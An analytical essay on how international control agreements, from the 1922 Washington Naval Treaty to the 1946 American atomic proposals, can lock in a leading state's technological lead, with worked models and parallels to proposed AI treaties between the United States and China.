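# International Control Agreements That Preserve the Leading Nation's Technological Advantage

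## How a control agreement can preserve a lead

International control usually means that states jointly govern a dangerous technology through common rules, inspections or joint ownership. Governments held talks on controlling battleships in 1921 and 1922 and atomic energy in 1946, and researchers have recently drafted similar schemes for artificial intelligence (AI). Usually one state, the leading power, is ahead in the technology when talks open, and it has an interest in rules that reduce the danger while preserving its lead.

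The leading power and the follower therefore disagree about timing. The leader will not give up its advantage until it can see that control works, since a partner who cheated could then overtake it. The follower will not accept control while that advantage lasts, because the rules would bind it when it is weakest. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the atomic proposals of the 1940s, note how hard it was to design a transition that kept both sides secure when only one had the bomb. Shared fear of the technology does not resolve the disagreement. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues against a proposed American-Chinese deal on AI on the grounds that two governments may both fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead and who inspects whom.

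International relations scholars treat this as a case of the security dilemma. A state that arms, or refuses to disarm, may want only safety, but its weapons make its neighbours less safe, so they arm in turn, which confirms the first state's fears. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* recounts how the political scientist Robert Jervis used the idea to explain why states with compatible goals can still end up in competition and at war. Good intentions are of limited help because they are hard to prove. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) argues that states can reveal their motives without endangering themselves only when offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. When a leading power insists on disarming last, the follower cannot tell from that behaviour whether the leader is being cautious or planning never to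 disarm.

### What counts as lock-in

An agreement causes lock-in when it makes an existing advantage last longer than it otherwise would have, whether or not anyone intended this. Identifying lock-in requires a comparison with what would have happened if the talks had failed, which no one can observe. A leader that is still ahead ten years after signing might have been ahead anyway, so its continued lead alone doesn't prove lock-in.

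A control agreement can preserve a lead whether or not its proposer intends it to. A government can gain an advantage from a rule it proposed purely out of fear of the technology, or seek an advantage and get none because it misjudged its rival. The aim is sometimes explicit, as when the AI company Anthropic writes that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Motives affect whether the other side trusts the proposal and whether lock-in is justified, but not how long the lead lasts.

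How much a restriction's duration matters depends on how long the lead would have lasted without it, and people are bad at predicting this. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Many officials later expected the atomic monopoly to last much longer. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. A clause that holds the follower back for five years matters far more to a negotiator who expects the monopoly to last four years than to one who expects it to last twenty. A permanent bar is different because the follower cannot wait for it to expire.

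An agreed regime also differs from an embargo. Export controls are national laws that restrict the sale of a technology abroad, imposed without the consent of the countries they shut out. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes an American framework for AI chips that capped sales to a second tier of countries and shut China out of advanced chips to preserve the American lead. An embargo can extend a lead further than most treaties would, but the excluded country makes no promise of restraint and has every reason to look for substitutes. The two can overlap when allies agree to deny a technology to a third party, because the members have consented to the regime but the countries it excludes have not.

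### Five routes to lock-in

The simplest way to preserve a lead is to agree to a freeze, which holds every party at its current level and so maintains the gap. A ban on any further training of AI models is one example. A freeze looks even-handed because the same rule binds everyone. A common ceiling also applies the same rule to everyone, but it sets an upper limit that those behind may catch up to. For example, a ban on models stronger than today's best would let followers keep training until they matched the leader.

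The order in which parties disclose, accept inspection, hand over facilities and disarm can also preserve a lead. If the follower must reveal its mines and laboratories before the leader gives anything up, the leader can leave the agreement after that step with the information and its arsenal intact. Zaidi and Dafoe find such a "hidden U.S. veto" in the Baruch Plan, the American atomic proposal of June 1946. Reversing the order puts the leader at risk instead, because a leader that disarms at once has nothing left to bargain with if the follower turns the inspectors away.

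Negotiators may also sort members into classes with different duties. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five recognised nuclear-weapon states may keep their weapons for the time being, and every other member renounces them. Such a rule preserves the lead only temporarily if other members can move into the upper class by passing a published test. But if membership of that class depends on what a state had done by some past date, no other state can ever join, and the inequality lasts until the upper class disarms.

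A state that controls who decides what counts as a violation and when a limit may rise can bend an agreement's other terms in its favour after everyone has signed. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who advised his country's delegation in 1946, expected any controlling body to be American in practice. Zaidi and Dafoe connect this suspicion with Moscow's insistence on the veto, the right of each permanent member of the UN Security Council to block a decision. A recent draft for AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives the United States and China the only initial seats on its Executive Council, on the ground that decision-making power should reflect geopolitical realities. This protects the two countries against the rest of the world more than against each other. Leaving out decision rules does not solve the problem.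 *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises another American-Chinese plan for having almost no procedures by which the two governments would jointly decide what to permit. Without such procedures, the outcome would presumably depend on bargaining power.

Know-how is the hardest of the five to remove, because a state can melt down its bombs or scrap its chips, but its engineers will remember how they built them. Breakout means leaving or cheating on an agreement and rebuilding the forbidden capability, and breakout time is how long that takes. Two states that have both disarmed can have very different breakout times. American planners saw this problem in early 1946 and proposed spreading internationally owned atomic plants across several countries, so that a collapse of the agreement would leave a rough balance of facilities. Withdrawal clauses raise the same issue for states that leave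 legally. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of four months for an AI agreement, because a state outside the agreement could buy enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and start building a data centre for them. The signatories should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that state, and four months is about the fastest that anyone has built a data centre of that class.

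### An example: twelve months ahead

Suppose state A is 12 months ahead of state B, meaning that B is now where A was a year ago. If we measure progress in months of A's work at its present pace, the gap at signing is 12 months. Suppose also that everyone complies and that A keeps its present pace except where a rule prevents it.

The rest depends on B, and this section compares three versions of it. In the first, B gains on A through its own research, making 1.25 months' worth of progress every month. In the second, B's own research matches A's pace. In the third, B also starts at A's pace, but only a fifth of that progress comes from its own research and the rest comes from copying A. Copying gets harder as there is less left to copy, so B's monthly progress is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the fraction of the original gap that remains. This equation has the same form as the one in *Agreements Have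 a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economist's model of a pause in AI development.

An input control is a restriction on what B needs to build the technology, such as uranium or advanced chips. Here it cuts B's own research by 40 percent but does not affect B's copying. With the ceiling below both, A and B are assumed to dismantle down to it within the first year. Each cell gives the gap after one year and after three years.

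| Rule | B gains by its own research | B keeps pace by its own research | B keeps pace mostly by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 9, then 3 | 12, then 12 | 12, then 12 |
| Freeze | 12, then 12 | 12, then 12 | 12, then 12 |
| Common ceiling at A's level | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 3.7, then 0 |
| Ceiling below both | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| Input control on B alone | 15, then 21 | 16.8, then 26.4 | 12.7, then 13.1 |

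The freeze keeps A's lead at 12 months in every cell, by definition, but it produces lock-in only where B was gaining. In that case, after three years, A holds nine months of lead that it would otherwise have lost. Where B was keeping pace, the freeze doesn't change the gap, and if B had been falling behind, a freeze would have helped B. Disagreements about whether a freeze is fair are therefore often disagreements about how the gap would change without one.

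The common ceiling at A's level eliminates the lead within three years whichever version of B one assumes, though a B that copies takes longer. Gan's formula gives the time B needs to catch a halted A as (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *dG*/*a*), where *a* is B's own research per month, *d* is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and *G* is the gap. With the numbers above (*a* = 0.2, *d* = 1/15, *G* = 12), B needs 24 months, twice the original lead. B advances quickly while there is much to copy, then closes the rest of the gap at its own slow pace. These results assume that the ceiling limits capability itself. AI proposals often cap compute, the computing power that trains and runs the models, and Finke points out that models keep improving under such a cap because algorithms and training data improve. A leader whose advantage lies in its algorithms could therefore stay ahead even with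 both sides at the compute limit.

The results for input controls depend the most on the assumptions. If B does its own research and had been keeping pace with A, an input control more than doubles the gap in three years, but the same control adds about one month if B copies. Gan's own simulations show a similar but weaker pattern. Starting from a catch-up time of 12 months, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months, while halving the rate of copying adds 2.9. Input controls also have less effect if B adapts. If a B that was gaining on A finds substitutes after a year and recovers its old pace, the gap at year three is 9 months instead of 21. Without the control, it would have been 3.

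The closest real case is China, where the split between homegrown and borrowed progress is uncertain. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, count smuggled chips, espionage and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) as borrowed progress, and argue that the figure to estimate is the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down. Even the present gap depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports a performance difference of just 2.7 percent. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown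 on distillation take hold. All the figures in months measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower still needs to catch up. A negotiator wants the forward-looking gap, but it is harder to estimate.

Even where the table shows a lead of zero, A could regain a lead if the agreement collapsed. Suppose the ceiling is below both states' old levels, B's research matches A's pace, and either state can rebuild what it once had four times as fast as it first built it. If the agreement collapses and both race back to A's old level, A covers the 12-month stretch between B's old level and its own in three months, because it is rebuilding. B needs the full 12 months, so A arrives nine months sooner, however low the ceiling was. The two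 would arrive together only if the know-how had faded completely, so that rebuilding took as long as building.

A freeze has the opposite weakness, because the gap stays the same size while its value to the leader declines. In Gan's model, both sides stop improving their AI models, but compute keeps doubling every six months. The follower starts six months behind, and a secret program launched on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader. A program launched after one year would need 8.6 months, and one launched after two years would need 5.7. This leaves the leader less time to notice and respond, so deterrence requires more monitoring. With the costs Gan assumes, the agreement stops being worthwhile to both sides after about 19 months. The inputs are illustrative and not estimates of any real country. The catch-up time shrinks because chips keep accumulating; if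 the parties also froze compute, it would stay at 12 months. If the follower cheated from the first day and the leader observed the full three-year pause, the follower would overtake the leader. In this model, the leader would still reach the most advanced stage first after restarting, because the follower would have nobody to copy once it was ahead.

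## The Washington Naval Treaty: a ratio fixed by consent, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 fixed the gap between the fleets of the leading naval powers: the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. It limited capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers that admirals of the time counted first when they compared navies. Japan, which was behind, agreed to a limit of three tons for every five that Britain and the United States could each keep. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, two years after Japan gave notice.

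### How existing fleets set the numbers

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by proposing that the three big naval powers abandon the capital ships they were building, start no new ones for ten years, and keep more or less what they already had afloat. The United States was offering to give up a lot. The historian Thomas Buckley, writing in Goldstein and Maurer's collection *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), reports that 15 of the 16 capital ships in the American programme of 1916 were still under construction, between 4 and 86 percent complete.

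The table shows the outcome, based on the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), published in Foreign Relations of the United States. The treaty lists French and Italian ships in metric tons, but the figures here are in its standard ton of 2,240 pounds.

| Power | Capital ships kept at first (tons) | Limit after replacement (tons) | Limit as share of the American | Aircraft carrier limit (tons) |
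|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | 217,700 | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 179,900 | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

Japan's 60 percent roughly matched the fleet it already had, as the ten ships on its list came to 60.2 percent of the American tonnage. Britain started well above the American figure and would come down to parity only as new ships replaced old ones. Buckley dates that parity to 1942. The treaty therefore began as a freeze and gradually became a set of unequal ceilings. France and Italy ended up at 1.67 to the American five, although the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, gives the final figure as 1.75, which was Hughes's opening offer.

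The choice of baseline mattered as much as the ratio, because Hughes counted finished ships. Buckley estimates that if all three large powers had completed their building programmes, the balance in 1928 would have been 10 American tons to 11 British and 9 Japanese. The Japanese delegates insisted on keeping one almost finished battleship, the *Mutsu*, and Britain and the United States each took two extra ships in exchange. France wanted a battle fleet as large as Japan's, but it had no big building programme to threaten anyone with and gave way.

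### Why Japan signed

Kato Tomosaburo, the admiral and navy minister who had drawn up the Japanese programme, doubted that Japan could ever complete it, so going from 90 percent of American strength to 60 may have been a less severe lock-in than it looks. The historian Sadao Asada, in the Goldstein and Maurer volume, quotes Kato telling a parliamentary budget committee in February 1919 that Japan was not up to a contest with the United States. A recession followed, and at the conference the Japanese delegates spoke of escaping "the burden of defense that stifles our industry", as quoted in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Japan was the weakest of the three and would have fallen much further behind in an open race, according to the United States Cryptologic History, an official series on codebreaking.

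That judgement assumes that the Americans would have kept racing. President Warren Harding's administration suspected that Congress would not pay to finish the 1916 ships, so Hughes may have given up ships that would never have been completed. Whether the treaty left Japan further behind than a race would have depends on which country would have stopped paying first, and Kato Tomosaburo thought it would have been Japan.

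He also won a concession that the tonnage figures do not show. In Article XIX the United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands, or to enlarge the repair facilities already there. The promise covered the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii, Singapore or the Japanese home islands. An American fleet sent to fight Japan would have to cross the ocean and then operate without a first-class dockyard nearby. Kato Tomosaburo considered this more important than haggling over a few points of the ratio, and at least some American officers also saw how much distance favored Japan. In 1927 Rear Admiral Hilary Jones told Japanese negotiators that even half the American tonnage would practically assure them of parity in their own waters. John Maurer, one of the volume's editors, concludes that Japan came out of the conference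 dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet.

Japanese planners had nevertheless wanted 70 percent, and American codebreaking helps explain why they got 60. Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, nicknamed the Black Chamber, read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, so Hughes knew the lowest ratio they would accept and that he could hold out for it. By the U.S. Army's count, Yardley's staff deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months. The United States Cryptologic History concedes that the same ratio "might have emerged anyway", since Britain and the United States both demanded it and the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's breaking point. Japan also had its own reasons for settling. In Asada's account, Kato Tomosaburo decided to accept as soon as he heard Hughes's opening speech.

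The disputed ten points came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. Officers on both sides thought this margin might decide a war. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert in the Japanese delegation, argued that the Americans could turn their industry to building warships once fighting began, whereas Japan would have to rely on the fleet it started with. He also held that a sovereign state was entitled to parity, so 70 percent was already a concession. Kato Tomosaburo overruled him. Asada relates that on the day Japan accepted the ratio, Kato Kanji was in tears, shouting that war with America had started.

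### Cruisers, London and the Japanese exit

The treaty limited new warships other than battleships and carriers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it left a large gap by not limiting their number. France had refused any such limit, and Britain, which wanted more cruisers to protect its empire, was happy to leave the objection to France. A leading navy still had to build ships to keep the advantage the ratio allowed. Britain and Japan soon began large cruiser programmes, but Congress was slower to pay for American ships. The United States Cryptologic History estimates that the actual ratio of British to American to Japanese strength slid from 5:5:3 to almost 5:4:3.

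At Geneva in 1927 the Americans tried to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The talks collapsed because the Americans and the British could not agree on how many cruisers each should have. By the time delegates met again, in London in 1930, Japan had 74 percent of the American tonnage in these smaller classes and more than 80 percent in heavy cruisers, by Kato Kanji's reckoning. Extending the 1922 ratio would have limited Japan to 60 percent, less than it already had.

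The London treaty largely met this demand. Japan got 69.75 percent of the American tonnage in the smaller classes overall, a quarter of a point less than it had asked for. It accepted a nominal 60 percent in heavy cruisers, but the Americans promised to delay three of theirs, which kept Japan slightly above 70 percent until 1936. It got parity in submarines at 52,700 tons, though it had asked for 78,000. The parties also agreed not to start any replacement capital ships from 1931 through 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, Article 1).

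Japan's share had risen, but much of its navy was angrier than before. Some of the anger had a military basis. Japanese war plans relied on submarines and heavy cruisers to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, and Japan's total submarine strength mattered regardless of how many the Americans had. The grievance was also eight years old by then. The naval academy's entering class of 1922 had been less than a fifth the size of the one before. Kato Kanji, who commanded the Combined Fleet from the end of 1926, tried to make up for missing ships with relentless night exercises. During one in August 1927, a double collision involving four cruisers caused 120 casualties, and he responded by calling for more drills.

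Kato Kanji, chief of the Naval General Staff in 1930, fought the terms of the London Naval Treaty. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted them over his objections, and an assassin fatally wounded Hamaguchi that November. Osumi Mineo, a navy minister from Kato Kanji's faction, later forced out the senior officers who had backed the treaties.

In November 1934 the Japanese ambassador to Washington, Hirosi Saito, told an audience in Philadelphia that his government wanted "a common upper limit for all navies" in place of the ratio, according to *No Ratios*, a press report in Papers Past. A common limit would have let Japan catch up. It would also have left Japan far stronger in the western Pacific than its two rivals, which had other oceans to patrol. The Americans rejected parity outright.

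Japan gave notice of withdrawal on 29 December 1934, under a clause that ended the treaty for all five powers if any one of them withdrew. In a statement published by the State Department, the Japanese government said that it had invited the others to give notice jointly, that none had accepted, and that it had no intention of expanding its navy. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, expressed regret but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty (Hull 1934, *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*). The powers met again in London from December 1935 to March 1936, but Japan did not sign the resulting treaty.

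### Did the inequality doom the treaty?

For over a decade the treaty stopped the most expensive part of the race. Before it, Britain planned to answer the American ships of 1916 with even larger ones, and Prime Minister David Lloyd George warned that a contest with the United States would bring the same tension as the one with Germany before 1914. Maurer credits the Washington and London treaties with delaying giant battleships for 15 years, until Japan began its *Yamato* class, and he considers the cruiser race of the 1920s cheap by comparison.

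The arms control analyst Bruce Berkowitz has argued that domestic politics would have stopped battleship construction even without the treaty. Maurer replies that two British attempts to reach a deal had failed in 1919, and that by the winter of 1920 to 1921 the British government had reluctantly decided to build. His reply is persuasive about Britain but less so about the United States, given what Harding's officials thought of Congress. The treaty's financial gain is also uncertain. Buckley notes that American naval spending stayed at around $350 million a year through the 1920s, partly because money saved on battleships went to aircraft carriers and naval aviation.

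Saito Makoto, an admiral and Japan's prime minister in 1933, is a good source for the argument that inequality ended the treaty. He attributed the navy's turmoil that year to Kato Kanji's antipathy towards the policy Kato Tomosaburo had followed at Washington. The ratio was easy to resent because it was a single number that anyone could quote. The treaty also gave Japan no way to earn a better one, because any amendment needed the agreement of the powers that were ahead.

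Yet the ratio was just as visible in 1928, when a committee of senior Japanese officers judged the treaty "on the whole advantageous", reasoning that it limited two industrial powers that could otherwise outbuild Japan by far more than five to three. France was especially incensed at having the same limit as Italy, so a government may care less about the size of its share than about which rival gets the same share. The changes between 1928 and 1934 were mostly outside the treaty: the Depression, the fighting in China, and the growing power of the military in Japanese politics. These strengthened the men who resented the ratio. A treaty with equal limits might well have failed in the same years, because by then Japan wanted territory that Britain and the United States would not concede.

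### Counting tons and counting AI

The treaty has been used to argue against signing any agreement on AI. *AI Dialogue with China*, an essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, was written in 2026 before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping and recommends talks but no binding limits. It argues that Japan left the naval treaty and built freely, while its former partners had spent years designing their fleets around limits that Japan no longer recognised. It also argues that AI would be even harder to limit by treaty, because counting a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) does not track its capability, an outsider cannot tell a compliant research programme from a cheating one, and "there is no equivalent of naval tonnage in the AI domain".

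Goldstein and Maurer write that the treaty regime slowed British and American rearmament in the 1930s, but the treaty cannot explain why the United States failed to build even the ships it was allowed. The R Street Institute attributes the treaty's failure to weak verification and the low penalty for defecting. Weak verification is a poor explanation for Japan's departure. Japan gave two years' notice under the treaty's terms, and the limits ran until the end of 1936, so better inspection would not have kept it in.

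The negotiators also had to invent a common measure of tonnage, because before 1922 each navy rated its ships by its own national system. They chose the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons and stores aboard but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The parties then reported their own figures to one another, with no inspectors to check them. Buckley counts this as a weakness, though he places most of the serious violations in the 1930s. Tonnage was also a crude measure, since the United States and Japan both modernised old battleships, making the same hull a better weapon. Still, a battleship is enormous and spends years in a shipyard, which put some limit on how much anyone could hide, whereas a training run has no such bulk.

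Compute is the closest equivalent to tonnage in AI, but like tonnage it is a crude measure, since models keep improving even when compute is capped. The R Street Institute's objection is therefore strong against a treaty modeled on the 1922 one, because nobody could write and then verify a clause allowing China 60 percent of American AI capability. The objection is much weaker against a limit on chips or a ban on particular kinds of training, since neither requires the parties to agree on how capable each of them is.

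## The first American plans for the atom, 1944 to March 1946

Between July 1944 and March 1946, scientists and officials drew up plans for putting atomic energy under international control. Only the United States had a bomb, or was close to having one, so a ratio like the one in the 1922 naval treaty made little sense. The planners instead argued about which American advantages to give up and in what order. These advantages were the scientific secrets, the manufacturing know-how, the plants, the uranium and the finished bombs. The later plans covered more of them but left the bombs until last.

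### From Bohr to Bush

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the memorandum he wrote for Roosevelt that July as a call for a complete exchange of information, with no detail on inspection, stages, raw materials or the disposal of weapons. Under this plan, the United States would have given up its secrecy at once, before it had a working bomb. Bohr had reason to think the secrecy was worth little. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, he knew that the Russians had been aware of the project since 1942, and he expected them to do all they could to catch up.

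Roosevelt and Churchill turned Bohr down in September 1944. Their agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), rejected telling the world about the bomb, provided for full American-British collaboration after the war, and called for enquiries into his activities.

Vannevar Bush feared that such a partnership would drive the Soviet Union to build its own bomb and might end in war. On 30 September, he and James Conant proposed an alternative in the memo where they estimated that other countries would need four years to catch up. The United States would share its science with every country, since they expected it to lose its value soon anyway, but keep the manufacturing and military details secret. In return, an international body would inspect atomic laboratories, factories and military sites everywhere, including the American ones. According to the Department of Energy's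 *First Steps Toward International Control*, the proposal never reached Roosevelt because neither Bush nor Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, forwarded it.

Stimson changed his mind about the terms several times in 1945. In April he told Harry Truman, in *Memorandum discussed with the President* (Stimson, 1945), that no other nation could match the American position for some years, but that the United States could not hold it indefinitely. In June he insisted on disclosing nothing until international control was in place. In July he suggested using the monopoly to change the character of the Soviet state, but by September he had concluded that this would not work. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* endorsed Stimson's new proposal, under which the United States would stop work on bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, and would offer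 to impound the bombs it had. This freeze would have removed the bombs from immediate use, but only the United States would have known how to make more.

Bush's plan of November 1945 was the first to have the United States give up its bombs in stages. First, a United Nations agency would spread scientific information and give scientists free access to basic research. Next, the UN would build up an inspection system while countries gradually exchanged information about raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret practical know-how. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after these steps were complete.

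That raised the question of what to do with the bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, tentatively suggested that the United States keep producing the explosive material but store it as metal bars and later invite international inspectors to check them. They wanted to show that the United States planned no surprise attack, and they acknowledged that the only drawback was some delay before it could use the material in bombs. American breakout time would have been short, and the stock of bars would have kept growing while the Soviet Union waited for the last stage.

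In December the State Department adopted a version drafted by two of its officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, and Secretary of State James Byrnes presented it to the Soviets in Moscow. It kept Bush's stages but allowed the parties to begin one before finishing the previous one. The United States could have kept its bombs under a strict sequence by declaring that inspection was still incomplete. With overlapping stages, it might have come under pressure to share its know-how while inspection was still patchy. The change therefore favoured the follower on paper, although somebody would still have had to decide when to start each stage. The Moscow meeting also agreed to set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission, for which the United States now needed a detailed proposal.

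### Why the consultants rejected inspection

Byrnes gave the job to a committee under Dean Acheson, his under secretary, whose other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and the former War Department official John McCloy. The committee appointed five consultants: David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and executives from a telephone company, a chemical company and General Electric. The consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

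The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, but unanimously gave up on it as the main safeguard. Their first reason was that producing atomic power and making bombs involve many of the same activities. If countries may mine uranium and run reactors for either purpose, an inspector has to judge what the owner intends to do with the product. Inspectors would also need to watch every step from the mine to the weapon and know as much as the people running the plants, since they could not search intelligently for a factory that used a principle they did not know.

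Barnard and colleagues thought the human problems were even worse. By one estimate, a single gaseous diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of any rank and keep track of scientists, perhaps even students. Good engineers would not want this dreary work, and the citizens of the inspected country would resent it. Every government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

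The consultants proposed banning the activity itself, whatever its purpose. If an international body alone were allowed to mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what the ore was for. This depended on uranium being a physical bottleneck. It was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, and thorium could yield explosives only with uranium to start the process. The consultants also believed that rich deposits occurred only in unusual geological conditions, so geologists would have a limited area to search.

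### What the Authority would own, run and license

The consultants called the new body the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits and run all the mines and refineries. It would also run the plants that separate uranium-235, the explosive isotope, and the reactors that make plutonium, including the American plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, and it would need that research to recognise new dangers. The consultants expected this work to attract better people than a police force could, and they wanted many of the engineers doing it to carry out inspections too.

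Countries and companies could do the rest under licence: build small research reactors, produce radioactive materials for medicine and industry, and eventually run power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts. The Authority would own the fuel and lease it to them. For each kilowatt a licensed reactor generated, the dangerous plants that made its fuel would have to generate about one more, so roughly half of all atomic power would remain an international monopoly.

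Some inspection would remain, mostly to find secret mines. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to grant access. A UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee the Authority. The consultants left the voting rules for later negotiation, and Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal that June, tried to remove the veto.

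### The mistake about denaturing

The licensing scheme relied heavily on "denatured" fuel, which was plutonium or uranium-235 mixed with another isotope of the same element to make it unsuitable for explosives but still usable in a reactor. Chemistry cannot separate isotopes of the same element, so a government that wanted bombs would need a separation plant. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

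The claim drew so much attention that Groves called together some of the project's leading scientists to qualify it. The State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April, with 12 signatories, including Oppenheimer and another of the consultants, Charles Thomas. They said that building a separation plant and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years, but that a country that already had a plant might need only months. They added that in some cases the denatured material could still be used to make a weaker bomb.

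Zaidi and Dafoe say that denaturing is not technically possible. That is too strong for uranium, because diluting it heavily with uranium-238 does prevent an explosion until somebody enriches it again. The claim is fair for plutonium, since the isotope mixtures from ordinary power reactors can still make a bomb. Licensed reactors running on plutonium would therefore have put bomb material within reach of many governments. Denaturing uranium would have held back other countries more than the United States, which had the large separation plants at Oak Ridge and could have re-enriched its uranium in months, while a country without a plant would have needed years.

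### When the bombs and plants would change hands

The consultants did not set a date for handing over American bombs or plants. They thought the Authority could work under many different timetables and that the choice should be negotiated. Acheson's committee was more protective of the American position. In its covering letter, it stressed that the United States had to stop making bombs only "at some stage", not necessarily when it proposed the plan or when the Authority opened. Wu's study for Congress, *The Baruch Plan* (1972), describes the committee as insisting on a step-by-step approach.

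The letter sketched four points at which the United States would disclose information and the order in which the Authority would take over physical assets. The table matches the disclosures to the takeovers.

| Point in the process | American disclosure | What the Authority takes over |
|---|---|---|
| UN talks on the plan | Enough theory to judge whether it could work | Nothing |
| Authority founded | Most of the remaining science | Raw materials |
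| Authority ready to run plants | Production know-how | Plants and reactors |
| Last stage | How to build a bomb | Explosives |

The Soviet Union would thus have had to open its territory to geologists and give up control of its uranium while the Americans still had their bombs and perhaps their plants. The March plan already contained this sequence, and Baruch's version made it harsher. Because the whole scheme depended on controlling uranium, the consultants suggested that the Authority might have to certify that it had raw materials under satisfactory control before it took on some of its other functions.

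Barnard and colleagues gave no firm estimate of how long the American lead would last, writing only that the situation would have "changed profoundly" within five to twenty years. That range covered most of the disagreement among the committee's members, since Groves expected the Soviets to need 20 years and Bush and Conant had said four. The committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to one year for a country with the industry, science and raw materials to build a bomb in five years. It doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could manage such a programme.

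The consultants acknowledged that international control would probably end the American monopoly sooner. Under the full plan, no country would own bombs, bomb material or the plants to make it. Completing the plan would therefore have ended the monopoly rather than locked it in, but an unfinished plan could have left the United States with its bombs and a survey of every other country's uranium.

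### A balance of plants

The consultants also planned for a collapse of international control, because any host government could seize the Authority's plants and a UN guard would be little more than a token. They proposed a "strategic balance", under which the charter would spread plants and stockpiles across countries so that if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs. The Authority would also keep its stocks small and, where possible, denatured. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war, which would give the others time to respond.

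They openly explained why other countries needed this. With every major plant in the United States, foreigners could rely only on American good intentions or on their own secret programmes.

The balance would not have existed for some years, however. The Authority would first have had to secure the raw materials, do its own research, and then design and build plants abroad. If the agreement had failed before then, the existing plants would still have been in the United States. Barnard and colleagues used this to reassure American readers, promising that the country would be "in a favorable position" throughout the transition, a promise that would have alarmed a Soviet reader.

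If the plan had instead run to completion and then collapsed, every major power would have had a plant to seize, but the Americans would also have had people who had already built bombs. The consultants said that only making weapons could provide this experience, and it would probably have let the Americans build new bombs sooner than a country without it. The Authority's international staff would have narrowed the gap by learning much of the same craft, but the committee's sequence left bomb design until last. I think these estimates imply a remaining American head start of months instead of years.

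Hidden bombs would have been a bigger problem. If the agreement had collapsed, nobody else could have made a useful number of weapons for a year, so even a handful of hidden bombs might have been decisive. The consultants suggested an interim system of records for the American production plants, but outsiders would have found it hard to check what those plants had made before the records began. A long transition would have made this worse if the United States had kept producing. Without any agreement, its arsenal grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, according to Zaidi and Dafoe.

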